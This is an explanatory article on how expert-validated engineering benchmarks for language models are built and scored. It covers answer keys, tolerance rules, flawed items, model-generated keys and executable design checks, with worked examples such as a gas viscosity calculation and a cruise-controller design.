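# Expert-validated benchmarks for engineering reasoning: answer keys, error review and the limits of accuracy

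## What an engineering benchmark consists of

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers put the same questions to several language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), score the replies and compare the totals. An engineering benchmark asks for things an engineering student or practising engineer works out, such as the deflection of a beam, the settings of a controller or the flow in a channel. The totals also matter outside research. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, call benchmarking a "practical gatekeeper" for choosing a model and deciding whether it is ready to use.

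An expert-validated benchmark relies on domain experts, people with professional or research training in the field, to write or check the correct answers. The quality of their work limits how reliable a score can be.

### The parts of an item

An item is one benchmark question together with everything needed to score it. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, built a benchmark of 2,250 engineering calculations, and one of them makes a convenient specimen. It asks for the viscosity of sulphur hexafluoride, a heavy gas, at 430 kelvin. The problem statement supplies a standard equation for gases at low density,

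μ = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ × √(M × T) / (σ² × Ω)

along with the molar mass M (146.06 grams per mole), the molecular diameter σ (5.128 ångströms, an ångström being 10⁻¹⁰ metres) and a correction factor Ω (1.1895). It requests the result in pascal-seconds.

The reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s, including the unit. The reference solution is the worked derivation of that answer. M times T is 62,805.8, and the square root of that times the constant gives a numerator of 6.690 × 10⁻⁴. The denominator, σ² times Ω, is 31.28, and dividing gives the viscosity. The last part, the scoring rule, defines what counts as a match. Here the model's number must agree with the reference answer to within a small tolerance, after allowing for common unit multiples such as milli- and kilo-. A benchmark's reference answers together form its answer key.

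Most benchmarks attach further records to each item. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a general academic exam, required every contributor to submit a rationale explaining the solution, a subject label, and a name and institution, so that someone is accountable for the item if it is wrong.

Qwen3-235B-2507, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered the viscosity question with 6.762 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s, about three times the correct value, and scored 0 on the item. The numbers in its working correspond to a molar mass in kilograms and a diameter in metres, but the constant in the equation holds only for grams and ångströms. With the converted inputs, the division gives 6.763 × 10¹³, but the model wrote 10⁻⁵ instead of 10¹³.

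Accuracy is the mean of such scores. Let sᵢ be 1 if the model's final answer to item i is scored correct and 0 if it is not. For N items,

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

which is simply the share of items with a correct final answer. When Kevian, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Large Language Models in Control Engineering*, tested the models of that year on 147 problems, Claude 3 Opus solved 86, for an accuracy of 58.5%. The definition has two consequences. Nothing in the derivation affects the figure, only the final answer does. And every item weighs the same, so the mix of topics shapes the result. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MechBench*, have 790 items on how mechanisms move and 94 on design trade-offs in their standard set of 1,791, and so the first topic counts more than eight times as much as the second in the overall mean. (They also report a version that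 weights the topics equally.)

Published scores often differ slightly from a simple average of 0s and 1s, though the logic is the same. Gull and colleagues give half a point when only some parts of an answer match, and Xia and colleagues score many items from 0 to 100.

### Answer formats and scorers

*MechBench* covers parallel mechanisms, machines in which several limbs join a base to a moving platform, as in a flight simulator. Its items illustrate the range of formats. One multiple-choice item describes a mechanism with ten independent joint motions before its loops close, seven of which become dependent after closure. The model must choose the mobility from four options (the answer is 3). In a fill-in item, the model must state how many rotations a ball joint permits. Numerical items like the viscosity question also require the model to produce the value itself. Open items require an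 explanation, a derivation or a design, such as a four-limb mechanism whose platform meets a given motion constraint.

The format of an item changes what it tests. Kevian and colleagues gave their models one problem in two forms, asking for a system's response to a sudden constant input. The correct response is 1 + e⁻²ᵗ. Asked to derive it, Claude 3 Opus answered 2 − 2e⁻²ᵗ and kept giving that answer when told to check its work. Given four options, it picked the right one. So did Gemini 1.0 Ultra, reasoning that the system is stable and the final value fits, but another option, 1 + e⁻ᵗ, also meets both conditions. Claude 3 Opus solved 86 of the 147 open problems, and GPT-4 solved 67. On the 100 problems that could be converted to multiple choice, GPT-4 led by 64 to 59. The two sets differ, since proofs and other awkward problems were dropped in the conversion, but the results suggest that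 even the ranking of two models can depend on the format.

Someone or something then has to compare the answer with the reference. A matching rule is a short program that checks for the same letter, the same text or a number close enough. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it works only where a correct answer has a predictable form. An LLM judge is a second language model that decides whether the answer and the reference agree. Phan and colleagues used one, OpenAI's o3-mini, because a model may write a fraction where the reference has a decimal. This arrangement is awkward because the best available tools for recognising that two differently worded answers mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested.

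Human experts can follow a correct solution that uses an unfamiliar method and notice when a right answer rests on faulty reasoning, but they are slow and expensive. Kevian and colleagues relied on a panel of experts for their open problems, and made the multiple-choice version so that people without training in control engineering could run the test.

Many benchmarks combine scorers. Xia and colleagues use a matching rule for plain multiple-choice questions and a rubric (a list of criteria with points) for explanations. For the hardest designs, they use an executable check, a program that tests whether the proposed mechanism's loops close and its platform moves as required.

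### Four reasons for a wrong mark

A model can score 0 because it made an error, as Qwen did with the viscosity. It can also score 0 for three other reasons, none of which is an error by the model.

The reference answer may be wrong, so Gull and colleagues planted errors in twenty problems to test whether their reviewers would notice. The reviewers caught all twenty. One error was in Manning's formula for the flow of water in an open channel, where the hydraulic radius (flow area divided by wetted perimeter) was raised to the power 3/4 instead of 2/3. For a channel with a hydraulic radius of 0.864 metres, this lowers the computed flow by about 1.2%, which is small enough to look plausible. If the error had gone into the published set, every model that used the correct formula would have been marked wrong.

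The problem may be ill-posed, meaning that it omits something the answer depends on or describes a situation that cannot occur. During review, Gull and colleagues sent two problems back to the experts with revised questions that stated the system, the form of the equation and the property data, all of which affect the answer. One expert still objected because a problem involved compressing organic compounds at temperatures above the point where they decompose. The equations still yield a number, but for a gas that would no longer exist. An item is flawed if its problem is ill-posed or its reference answer is wrong, incomplete or not unique, and auditors have found flawed items in several widely used benchmarks.

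Finally, the scorer may mark down a correct answer. One *EngTrace* item asks for a signal after a processing step that keeps every third sample, and its reference answer is cos(15πn/8). A model answered cos(πn/8), which is the same sequence for whole numbers n because 15π/8 is 2π minus π/8. The automatic check searched for the three numbers in the reference, found one, and gave half credit. Two experts judged the answer fully correct. When experts reviewed a sample of answers that the check had scored incorrect, 75 of their 86 judgments agreed with the check and 8 called the answer correct. The check also made the opposite error when it passed a waiting time of 3.44 minutes. The reference was 3.45 and the unrounded value 3.4475, and both experts marked the answer wrong.

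All four reasons for a wrong mark add 0 to the sum, so the final percentage does not show which one applied. This matters more as models improve. Suppose 3 items in 100 have a wrong reference answer that no model reproduces. Those items account for 3 of the 40 wrong marks for a model that scores 60%, but 3 of the 5 for a model that scores 95%.

### Why the answer key needs engineers

Answers to engineering problems are harder to check than answers to school arithmetic, and units are the simplest example. In one round of Gull and colleagues' review, two of fifteen hand calculations by experts failed to match the reference because the experts had answered in pascals and the reference was in kilopascals, though nobody had made a mistake. A checker needs some knowledge of the subject to distinguish this mismatch from a real error by a factor of a thousand, which is common and serious in engineering.

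Sign conventions cause similar trouble. One engineer may report the sag of a beam as a negative displacement and another as a positive deflection. Gull and colleagues therefore ignore the sign of a numerical answer. When they tried enforcing it, 310 verdicts across 20 of their 150 problem types got worse. However, ignoring the sign also passes answers whose sign is actually wrong.

Much of engineering also rests on assumptions that specialists leave unstated. In a parallel mechanism, overall mobility, the motion of the platform and motion internal to the limbs are different quantities, so a question that uses only the word "mobility" may have several defensible answers. Xia and colleagues require each item to state the base, the platform, how the limbs connect, the joint types, the geometry and the actuation. Some of their items deliberately omit a condition, and the model must identify what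 is missing and explain why it matters. Naser and colleagues regard this as central to engineering competence. They argue that a model's answer can sound helpful while overlooking missing data or introducing an assumption that invalidates the solution.

Design problems are the hardest case, because they have many right answers. One problem in Kevian and colleagues' set asks for the two gains of a cruise controller, the numbers that set how strongly the throttle responds to an error in speed. The car must recover from a change of slope in about ten seconds, without oscillating. The reference solution gives gains of 48.94 and 11.76. Claude 3 Opus made a calculation slip and proposed 48.1 and 10.4. The second gain is about 12% below the reference, so a matching rule with any ordinary tolerance would reject it. But the proposed gains give a stable system that does not oscillate on its own and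 settles in roughly the required time. Assessing such an answer requires knowledge of control engineering. Kevian and colleagues judged the reasoning correct and the slip minor. They also noticed that the proposed gains would make the car overshoot when the driver selects a new speed, which the problem had not clearly ruled out.

Recent design benchmarks deal with this by testing a design's function without prescribing its form. For example, *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) specifies a toolbox whose lid must open to a set angle against a stop and close again with the hinge pin still in place. Any geometry that does this is valid. The risk remains when a benchmark compares a design with a stored reference. *StructureClaw* (2026), which tests structural engineering workflows, acknowledges that its references may not cover every equivalent solution.

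### From broad exams to engineering sets

Modern benchmarks of this kind started out broad. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a smaller set of difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions written by specialists. Both are easy to score automatically, but neither can accommodate much of what is described above. Naser and colleagues say that MMLU's format does not support engineering tasks.

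Benchmarks covering a single engineering field filled part of the gap. Kevian and colleagues published ControlBench in 2024. Its problems come from a textbook and from undergraduate courses at the universities of Michigan and Illinois, and 26 of them require reading a plot or diagram.

By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Phan and colleagues responded with *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, selected because the models of the time mostly failed them. They excluded open-ended questions, and therefore most of engineering design, so that a machine could verify the answers.

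Benchmarks spanning several branches of engineering appeared in the same period. *EngiBench* (2025) sorts its tasks into three levels, from recalling knowledge to open-ended modelling. *EngTrace* covers five branches with 150 templates, which are short programs that generate new numbers for a problem and compute the reference solution. The ERI set of Naser and colleagues is far larger, with 57,750 records across nine fields, and includes troubleshooting and design as well as calculation. *MechBench*, by Xia and colleagues (November 2026), covers a single field but adds a separate, harder tier of analysis and design tasks. The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 96 out of 100 on the standard tier and 60 on the harder one.

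There is still no settled way to build or run these tests. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026. Its request, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

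## How experts choose and write the problems

Benchmark builders first decide which parts of engineering to cover and how much each part counts. They then find or write the problems, grade their difficulty, and try to exclude any that appeared in models' training data.

### Fixing the coverage

Engineering has an advantage over most subjects when choosing problems, because professional bodies publish lists of what an engineer should know. In the United States, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) runs the licensing exams. Its *Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) Mechanical CBT Exam Specifications* (2020) set 110 questions in six hours for the entry-level exam and give a range for each area, such as six to nine questions on mathematics. For the later professional exam, NCEES's *Mechanical—Thermal and Fluid Systems CBT Exam Specifications* (2025) allow nine hours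 for 80 questions and call for design and application as well as analysis. Course syllabi cover many of the same topics. Virginia Tech's *Fundamentals of Engineering Exam (FE Exam)* (2026) matches topics in the civil exam to its courses.

Gull and colleagues started from such lists: the criteria of ABET, which accredits engineering degrees, the NCEES specifications, the "bodies of knowledge" of two professional societies, and standard textbooks. They then prompted three language models to act as curriculum designers and settled on 15 domains and 42 areas by majority vote. The same models scored the importance of each area from 1 to 5, and those scores guided how many problem types each area received. Experts wrote the problems, but language models largely determined the weight of each topic. The set also omits anything without a computable answer, so it would be hard to include ethics and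 professional practice, which the civil licensing exam covers in four to six questions.

Naser and colleagues planned the ERI set as a grid. They divided nine fields into 55 subdomains and crossed these with seven task types and three difficulty tiers, which gives 1,155 cells of 50 items each, or 57,750 items in total. Equal cells keep one common kind of question from dominating the average, and they let a researcher look up results for a specific combination, such as graduate-level troubleshooting in heat transfer.

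But a grid also weights fields by their number of subdomains. Fire science and electrical engineering have six each, so each supplies 6,300 items, although electrical engineering is a far larger profession. An ambiguous label also affects every cell that uses it. The label CODE, which covers 8,250 items, means guidance on codes and standards in ERI's table of task types but writing computer programs in its difficulty rubric.

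Organisers who use an open call for questions give up most of this control. Anyone with suitable expertise could submit to *Humanity's Last Exam*, and its organisers particularly emphasised mathematics. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026), reports that 41% of the final questions are mathematics and 4%, or about 100, are engineering.

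### Adapting existing problems

Teaching is the easiest source of good problems. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) uses only problems that instructors wrote for real courses. Its builders chose problems with several steps of reasoning and a checkable answer, and domain experts then reviewed each one. Classroom use also helps catch errors, since students tend to complain when the official answer is wrong. However, the mix of subjects depends on which problems are available, and the text-only part has 113 physics problems but only 17 in electrical engineering. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, also stays close to undergraduate and graduate curricula.

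*EngiBench* draws its two easier levels from university material and from engineering questions in public benchmarks, including MMLU. The 43 problems in its open-ended level come from a search of nearly 1,000 modelling-competition questions, in which the researchers kept only those with official scoring rubrics. They turned formulas, tables and diagrams into text, and 20 PhD students and practising engineers reviewed the results.

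An adapted item inherits its source's answer, including any error in it. It may also be in the training data of the models under test, because textbooks, solution manuals and public benchmarks circulate online. A model can then recall the answer without solving the problem. *EngiBench* therefore rewrote problems with a new setting and new numbers, and even strong models scored lower. It cites a similar result in school mathematics, where researchers wrote new questions in the style of a public set and saw drops of up to 8%. Rewriting can introduce new errors, though, because someone has to compute a new reference answer for the new numbers.

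### Writing new problems

Original problems are much less likely to be in the training data, but they take experts time to write. Gull and colleagues' experts wrote problem templates by hand, using textbooks and engineering handbooks as sources. *Humanity's Last Exam* divided the work among many contributors and required original questions or non-trivial combinations of published information. It also accepted unpublished research.

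The more original a question is, the fewer people can check it. Some contributors based questions on their own experiments, which the organisers wanted because the answers would not be easy to find online. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that outside reviewers often find such answers difficult to verify. In several cases, whether an answer was valid depended on something only one reviewer knew about, such as a decades-old paper. If a contributor makes a mistake in such a question, there may be nobody else in the process who would notice it.

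### Drafting with a language model

A language model can write a draft in seconds for experts to review. Xia and colleagues call their version of this procedure MechForge. They first sorted papers, textbooks, teaching materials and programs by intended use. A language model then proposed a list of topics, and researchers checked the list against passages from the sources.

For each item, a model received a topic, the supporting passages and a required format, and returned a question, a proposed answer and scoring points. The researchers also wrote programs that generated further items with answers known by construction. A second model checked whether the evidence supported the answer and whether the question stated enough conditions. Two researchers, one after the other, then reviewed every item, settled their disagreements, and revised or rejected items that failed. They also confirmed the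 difficulty label and the rubric.

Human review is the weak point, because reading a plausible answer is easier than deriving one. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may follow its reasoning and make the same mistake. A second reviewer helps most when they haven't seen the first verdict, but Xia and colleagues do not claim that their second stage was blind or independent.

They also put each source in one group with everything derived from it, including rewrites and generated variants, and withheld the test groups when they trained their own model, MechGPT. This makes the test fair for MechGPT, but commercial models may have been trained on the same textbooks. The reference answers remain on a private server.

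*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) involved experts earlier. Its 377 questions concern 107 large engineering drawings, such as machine assemblies, floor plans and road alignments. Annotators with an engineering background started from something a person would need to find out from the drawing, then specified the object in question, the evidence needed and what a complete answer must contain. Language models helped draft questions, answers and wording, and the annotators checked every candidate against the drawing. Some prompts also asked a model to propose questions from a complete drawing, so the division of work between annotators and models was less strict in practice.

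Checking an answer against a drawing is more concrete than checking a derivation, because the reviewer can look for the dimension or the label. The check is essential when a model drafts the answers. The best of the eleven models that Li and colleagues tested answered about 53% of the questions correctly, so a model of similar ability would often draft a wrong answer.

### Generating from a taxonomy

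ERI used a language model for nearly every step after defining the grid. For each cell, it prompted GPT-5 Mini with the field, subdomain, task type and difficulty. Each call returned five questions with answers, and ten calls filled the cell. Software then removed malformed records, exact duplicates and texts that were too short or too long. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the quality of a random tenth of the remaining records. The three published splits contain 53,429 records, and the test answers are public, so later models may have trained on them.

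No expert worked through the items. Naser and colleagues defend the method by arguing that engineering problems have explicit criteria of correctness and follow standard textbook patterns, which a model can reproduce. They also cite *EngTrace* as an earlier benchmark made of synthetic problems. The comparison is weak because experts wrote the templates for *EngTrace* and a program computes each answer, whereas a language model generated both the questions and the answers in ERI.

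### What agreement between models can establish

Naser and colleagues used agreement between models to look for errors in this answer key. They ran seven models on a tenth of the items, and three LLM judges scored each response from 1 to 5 against the reference answer. The three strongest models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the items. Naser and colleagues argue that if a reference answer were wrong, at least one of these models would have answered correctly and lost points for it. The strong models scored 3 or lower on only 1.7% of the items, which they treat as an upper bound on systematic invention in the reference answers.

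The bound holds only if strong models rarely make the same mistake as the model that wrote the key, but there is good evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

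Repeated agreement by one model is no safer as evidence that an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered GPQA questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong in 48% of cases. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a smaller check with newer Claude models found similar overconfidence.

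If the strong models repeated a hypothetical 60% of the errors in ERI's key, only the other 40% could produce low scores. A flagged share of 1.7% would then be compatible with errors in about 4% of the reference answers. Nobody has measured the true overlap for ERI, and it may be much lower, since written answers can differ in more ways than multiple-choice answers.

Naser and colleagues also argue that errors in the key affect all models equally and so leave the ranking intact. This would be true if all models were equally likely to make the same errors as the key. They say that the generator, the tested models and the judges have no common training pipeline. However, OpenAI made the model that wrote the key (GPT-5 Mini), the top-ranked model (GPT-5) and one of the judges (GPT-4.1 Mini). Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, so GPT-5 may have gained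 points from errors in the key that lowered other models' scores.

It is more informative when models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, that all 37 tested models failed. Every model chose the same "wrong" option on one question, and 36 of the 37 did so on six others. Flaws in the test explained some of this agreement. In ERI, the 1.7% comes to about 90 of the more than 5,000 items tested, which specialists could review in a few days. Naser and colleagues plan a human-verified subset for the next version.

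### Grading difficulty

Most groups ask experts to judge difficulty by the work a problem requires. Gull and colleagues' experts considered how many principles a problem combines, how advanced the mathematics is and how long its chain of dependent steps is. Li and colleagues graded questions by the details needed from the drawing. A medium question needs a limited set of details, and a hard one needs details from several regions or views that depend on one another. All eleven models scored lower on the hard questions.

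*EngiBench* illustrates its three levels with drone problems. At the lowest level, a drone draws 200 watts for 30 minutes, and the model must find the energy used (360,000 joules). At the middle level, the drone flies 6 kilometres at 30 kilometres per hour, drawing 180 watts on the flat half and 20% more on the uphill half, and the model must decide whether an 8,000 mAh battery at 11.1 volts is enough. The trip takes 39.6 watt-hours and the battery holds 88.8, so the battery is enough. At the highest level, the model must design a delivery drone for a city and justify the trade-offs between range, payload and cost.

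In ERI, the prompt specified the difficulty tier, but the results suggest that the generator did not follow it closely. Scores were lowest on the graduate items, and the professional items, which were supposed to be harder, fell in between. Alternatively, professional problems may be hard in ways that a written question does not capture, such as liability or missing site data.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

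*Humanity's Last Exam* screened questions by testing them on language models. Contributors had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with two more models for text-only questions. A question with a written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

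To attract experts, the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Every contributor with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. A question could win a prize only if the models failed to answer it and the organisers selected it.

This filter can raise the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which (5%) have wrong reference answers. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes 760 and leaves 190. If no model reproduces a wrong reference answer, all 50 flawed questions stay in. The surviving set then has 240 questions, 50 of which (21%) are flawed.

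In general, if f is the flawed share of submissions and p the share of sound questions that the models solve, then

flawed share after filtering = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p))

Better models increase the share of flawed questions among those that pass. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, just over half of the questions that pass are flawed. Retries may add to the problem, because a contributor who edits a question until the models fail could make it harder or merely confusing, and either version passes.

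The filter in the example removes sound questions but leaves the 50 flawed ones, raising the flawed share from one in twenty to one in five. This would help a reviewer who solved every remaining question, because errors would turn up more often. The reviewers of *Humanity's Last Exam* had graduate degrees in their fields, and they and the organisers cut the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates and then to a public set of 2,500 and a private set. But Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, because many questions were so specialised. If reviewers in the example caught half of the flawed questions and kept all the sound ones, 25 of the remaining 215 would still be flawed, or 12%. The organisers' own audit later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers.

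Phan and colleagues still had a strong reason to filter the questions. Benchmarks such as MMLU could no longer distinguish the leading models, and a new exam full of questions those models could answer would have had the same problem from the start. Because chance plays a part in a model's answers, the models used for screening got between 2.7% and 8.0% of the final questions right. The organisers could have removed those questions but left them in. They caution that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

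Xia and colleagues had experts assign difficulty without considering how models performed, which avoids this kind of selection. However, the best model scored close to full marks on their standard tier from the start.

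## Reference answers and scoring rules

An expert's solution to an engineering problem is often a page of working that ends in a result. Before a program can score responses against it, someone has to decide which part of the result counts and how much a response may differ from it. For a calculation with one correct value, a short formula can express these decisions. A design problem usually has many correct answers, so its scorer has to check what the proposed design does.

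### Turning a solution into a target

A question may ask for newtons and a model may answer in kilonewtons, so the program that scores *EngTrace* tries a fixed list of conversion factors: 60, 100, 1,000, 3,600, a million, a billion, a trillion and their inverses. It applies them regardless of the unit the model wrote. This lets it accept correct answers in an unexpected unit, but also answers that are wrong by exactly a factor of a thousand. Gull and colleagues tried a stricter version that, among other changes, allowed a factor only where the written unit justified it. No model's accuracy changed by more than 0.8 percentage points, so the tested models probably made few such mistakes.

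Most items don't specify how many digits the answer should have. In 17 of the 150 problem templates, the question prescribes the rounding, for instance an order quantity in whole units, and the program accepts only an answer that matches the reference to those exact digits. If the reference is 1,205 units, an answer of 1,204 is wrong by the terms of the question, though few engineers would call it a failure of reasoning. Such cases matter most for strong models. The five best models in the *EngTrace* results gave 126 answers that the program marked incorrect, and 38 of those were within 0.2% of a reference with prescribed digits.

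Some answers are formulas, which have many equivalent forms. For five of its nine templates with formula answers, *EngTrace* uses an algebra library to evaluate the response and the reference answer at several values of the variable, and accepts the response if the results agree. Gull and colleagues compared this method with 30 expert judgments that had not been used to design it. The method accepted no wrong formulas but rejected 16% of those the experts considered correct.

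Answers with several parts are harder to score. The *EngTrace* program accepts a part if any number in the final answer matches it, without checking which quantity the number belongs to, so a model that swaps two results can get full marks. Experts reviewed answers that had received half credit because only some parts matched. In 18 of their 36 judgments, they rated the answer fully correct, and in 9 they rated it wrong. In some of the fully correct answers, the model had written a power of ten once for a whole vector, and the program had failed to apply it to each component.

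Assumptions are the hardest part to write down, because the expert may not notice making them. In *MechBench*, Xia and colleagues store acceptable alternatives and typical errors with each reference answer. This helps only with alternatives that someone anticipated.

### How close is close enough

For a numerical answer, *EngTrace* accepts the model's value ŷ as a match for the reference value y if, for at least one conversion factor c,

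|c·ŷ − y| ≤ max( ε·|y| , min( c·u(ŷ), 0.01·|y| ) , u(y) )

The left side is the error after conversion. The right side is the tolerance, which is the largest of three terms. The first term allows an error of 0.2% of the reference, since ε is 0.002. The other two use u, which is one unit in a number's last displayed digit, so u(3.45) is 0.01. The second term allows for rounding in the model's answer, up to 1% of the reference, and the third allows for rounding in the reference itself. The program also compares the two values without their signs.

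The 1% cap stops a model from gaining credit by giving too few digits. The viscosity of sulphur hexafluoride in the earlier example is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ Pa·s. An answer of 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ has an error of 0.001 × 10⁻⁵, well inside the 0.2% allowance of about 0.004 × 10⁻⁵. An answer of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ has an error of 0.039 × 10⁻⁵. An allowance of one unit in the last digit, 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, would cover this error, but the cap reduces the allowance to 0.021 × 10⁻⁵, so the answer fails.

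The program accepted the waiting time of 3.44 minutes, but two experts rejected it because the unrounded value, 3.4475, does not round to 3.44. The reference is 3.45, so the error is 0.01. The tolerance is the largest of three terms, 0.0069, 0.01 and 0.01, so the answer passes with an error equal to the tolerance. If the rule allowed only half a unit in the last digit, as correct rounding requires, the tolerance would be 0.0069 and the answer would fail. This stricter rule would change a model's accuracy by up to 2.6 percentage points.

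The formula does not help with the other disputed answer, cos(πn/8), where the reference is cos(15πn/8). The two signals are identical for every whole number n, but their coefficients of n are 0.393 and 5.890, which no sensible tolerance would treat as equal. Substituting values for n would show that the signals match only if the program were restricted to whole numbers, as it should be because n counts samples. At n = 0.5, for example, the formulas give 0.98 and −0.98.

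The exact size of the tolerance ε seems to matter little. Of the 22,635 numerical answers that the program accepted, 93.1% were within 0.2% of the reference. When Gull and colleagues halved or doubled ε, no two models with a statistically significant difference between them changed order.

### A problem with many correct answers

In the cruise-control problem from Kevian and colleagues, a car's speed v (in metres per second) follows

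2085·v′ + 23.2·v = 40·u + 108.4 − F

where v′ is the acceleration, u is the throttle and F is the force of gravity along a sloping road. The controller sets the throttle from the speed error e = 29 − v:

u = 14.11 + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt

The gain Kp sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, and Ki sets how strongly it reacts to the accumulated error. The task is to choose gains that make the car stable, correct for a change in slope within about ten seconds and avoid oscillation.

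At 29 metres per second on a flat road the constant terms cancel, since 23.2 × 29 and 40 × 14.11 + 108.4 both equal 672.8. Substituting the controller into the first equation then leaves

2085·e′ + (23.2 + 40Kp)·e + 40Ki·∫e dt = F

Differentiating once, holding F constant and looking for errors that change as exp(st) gives the characteristic equation

2085s² + (23.2 + 40Kp)s + 40Ki = 0

The equation's two roots, which engineers call poles, determine how an error changes over time. If both are real and negative, the error decays without oscillating, at a rate set mainly by the pole nearer zero. If they are complex, the error oscillates, and if either has a positive real part, the error grows.

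Textbooks write the same equation as s² + 2ζωs + ω² = 0, where ω sets the speed of the response and ζ the damping. Matching the coefficients gives

ω² = 40Ki / 2085 and 2ζω = (23.2 + 40Kp) / 2085

The reference solution picks ζ = 1, the least damping that avoids oscillation. With that choice, the response comes within 5% of its final value after about 4.75/ω seconds. Setting this to ten seconds gives ω = 0.475, and therefore

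Ki = 2085 × 0.475² / 40 = 11.76

Kp = (2 × 0.475 × 2085 − 23.2) / 40 = 48.94

Two of these steps are the solver's choices. The problem permits any damping of 1 or more and does not define "within about ten seconds" as a 5% settling time. Other choices lead to different gains. For example, a design with poles at −0.35 and −0.88 settles in the same ten seconds without oscillating, but it requires gains of 63.5 and 16.1, which are 30% and 37% above the reference values.

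The table shows the results of the equations for the reference design and four others. The "dip left" is the share of the largest drop in speed that remains ten seconds after the slope changes. Overshoot is how far the car's speed passes a newly selected speed, as a share of the change in selected speed.

| Design | Kp | Ki | Poles | 5% settling time | Dip left after 10 s | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
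| Reference | 48.94 | 11.76 | −0.475 (twice) | 10.0 s | 11% | 13% |
| Alternative with more damping | 63.5 | 16.1 | −0.35, −0.88 | 10.0 s | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Opus, first answer | 48.1 | 10.4 | −0.33, −0.60 | 11.4 s | 16% | 12% |
| The poles Claude intended | 15.1 | 1.04 | −0.1, −0.2 | 37 s | 93% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus, after a hint | 200 | 5 | −0.025, −3.82 | 120 s | 81% | 0.3% |

A rule that compared gains with a tolerance of a few per cent would reject the alternative design, which is as good as the reference. It would also reject Claude's first answer because of the second gain. Testing the requirements instead would show that Claude's design is stable, does not oscillate and settles in 11.4 seconds. The item writer has to set a numerical limit for "about ten" seconds to determine whether 11.4 passes. They also have to choose how to measure settling, because the reference design would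 fail if the dip had to shrink to 5% of its peak within ten seconds.

In its working, Claude aimed for poles at −0.1 and −0.2 before making the slip that Kevian and colleagues considered minor. Those poles would give a settling time of 37 seconds, nearly four times the limit. They require a second gain of 1.04, but Claude got 10.4. The arithmetic errors turned a design that was far too slow into an acceptable one. A test of the requirements would pass the design without revealing this, and the experts, who read the derivation, apparently missed it too.

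Kevian and colleagues then reworded the problem to require an overshoot below 1%, which the reference gains would not have met either. After a hint about the cause of overshoot, Claude proposed gains of 200 and 5, and the researchers confirmed that these met the new requirement. But the reworded problem still asked for disturbances to be rejected in about ten seconds, and with these gains 81% of the dip remains after ten seconds. The dip is only about a third as deep as with the reference gains, so a driver might not mind, but a scorer would still have to retest this requirement along with the new one.

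### Testing what a design does

An executable check automates such tests. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces *EngDesign*, a benchmark built around such checks, with 101 design tasks in nine disciplines. The paper gives the example of a temperature controller for a stirred tank, for which infinitely many designs meet the specification. The model must return its design in named fields, such as a gain or a piece of code, separate from its reasoning. A program reads those fields, runs a simulation suited to the discipline and compares the results with the requirements, which for a controller might include settling time and overshoot. The program outputs a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log. A stable controller that meets only some of the performance requirements might earn 20 points.

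Every task also comes with a reference design that meets all the requirements. It proves that the task is possible and would expose a check so strict that even a good design fails. Unlike a reference answer to a calculation, it is never compared with the model's response during scoring.

Xia and colleagues tested whether their checker for *MechBench* credits correct designs and penalizes incorrect ones. No model earned any credit on 35 items that asked for a mechanism to follow a given path, and a faulty checker could have explained this. But all 35 reference designs passed, and for ten of the items the researchers found separate constructions that also earned full marks. When they altered correct designs by changing a joint type, the direction of an axis or the target path, the checker rejected the designs or limited their scores. Because many sets of vectors can describe the ways a platform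 can move, the checker accepts any set that spans the correct space.

An executable check can wrongly accept a design whose faults lie outside the simulated conditions. The cruise controller could pass every test above and still demand more throttle than the engine has, because the equations contain no limit on u. The check can also wrongly reject a sound design that the program cannot read or that does not fit the fixed fields. Cost and access also limit who can repeat the scoring, because 34 of the *EngDesign* tasks need specialised software such as MATLAB, which requires a licence.

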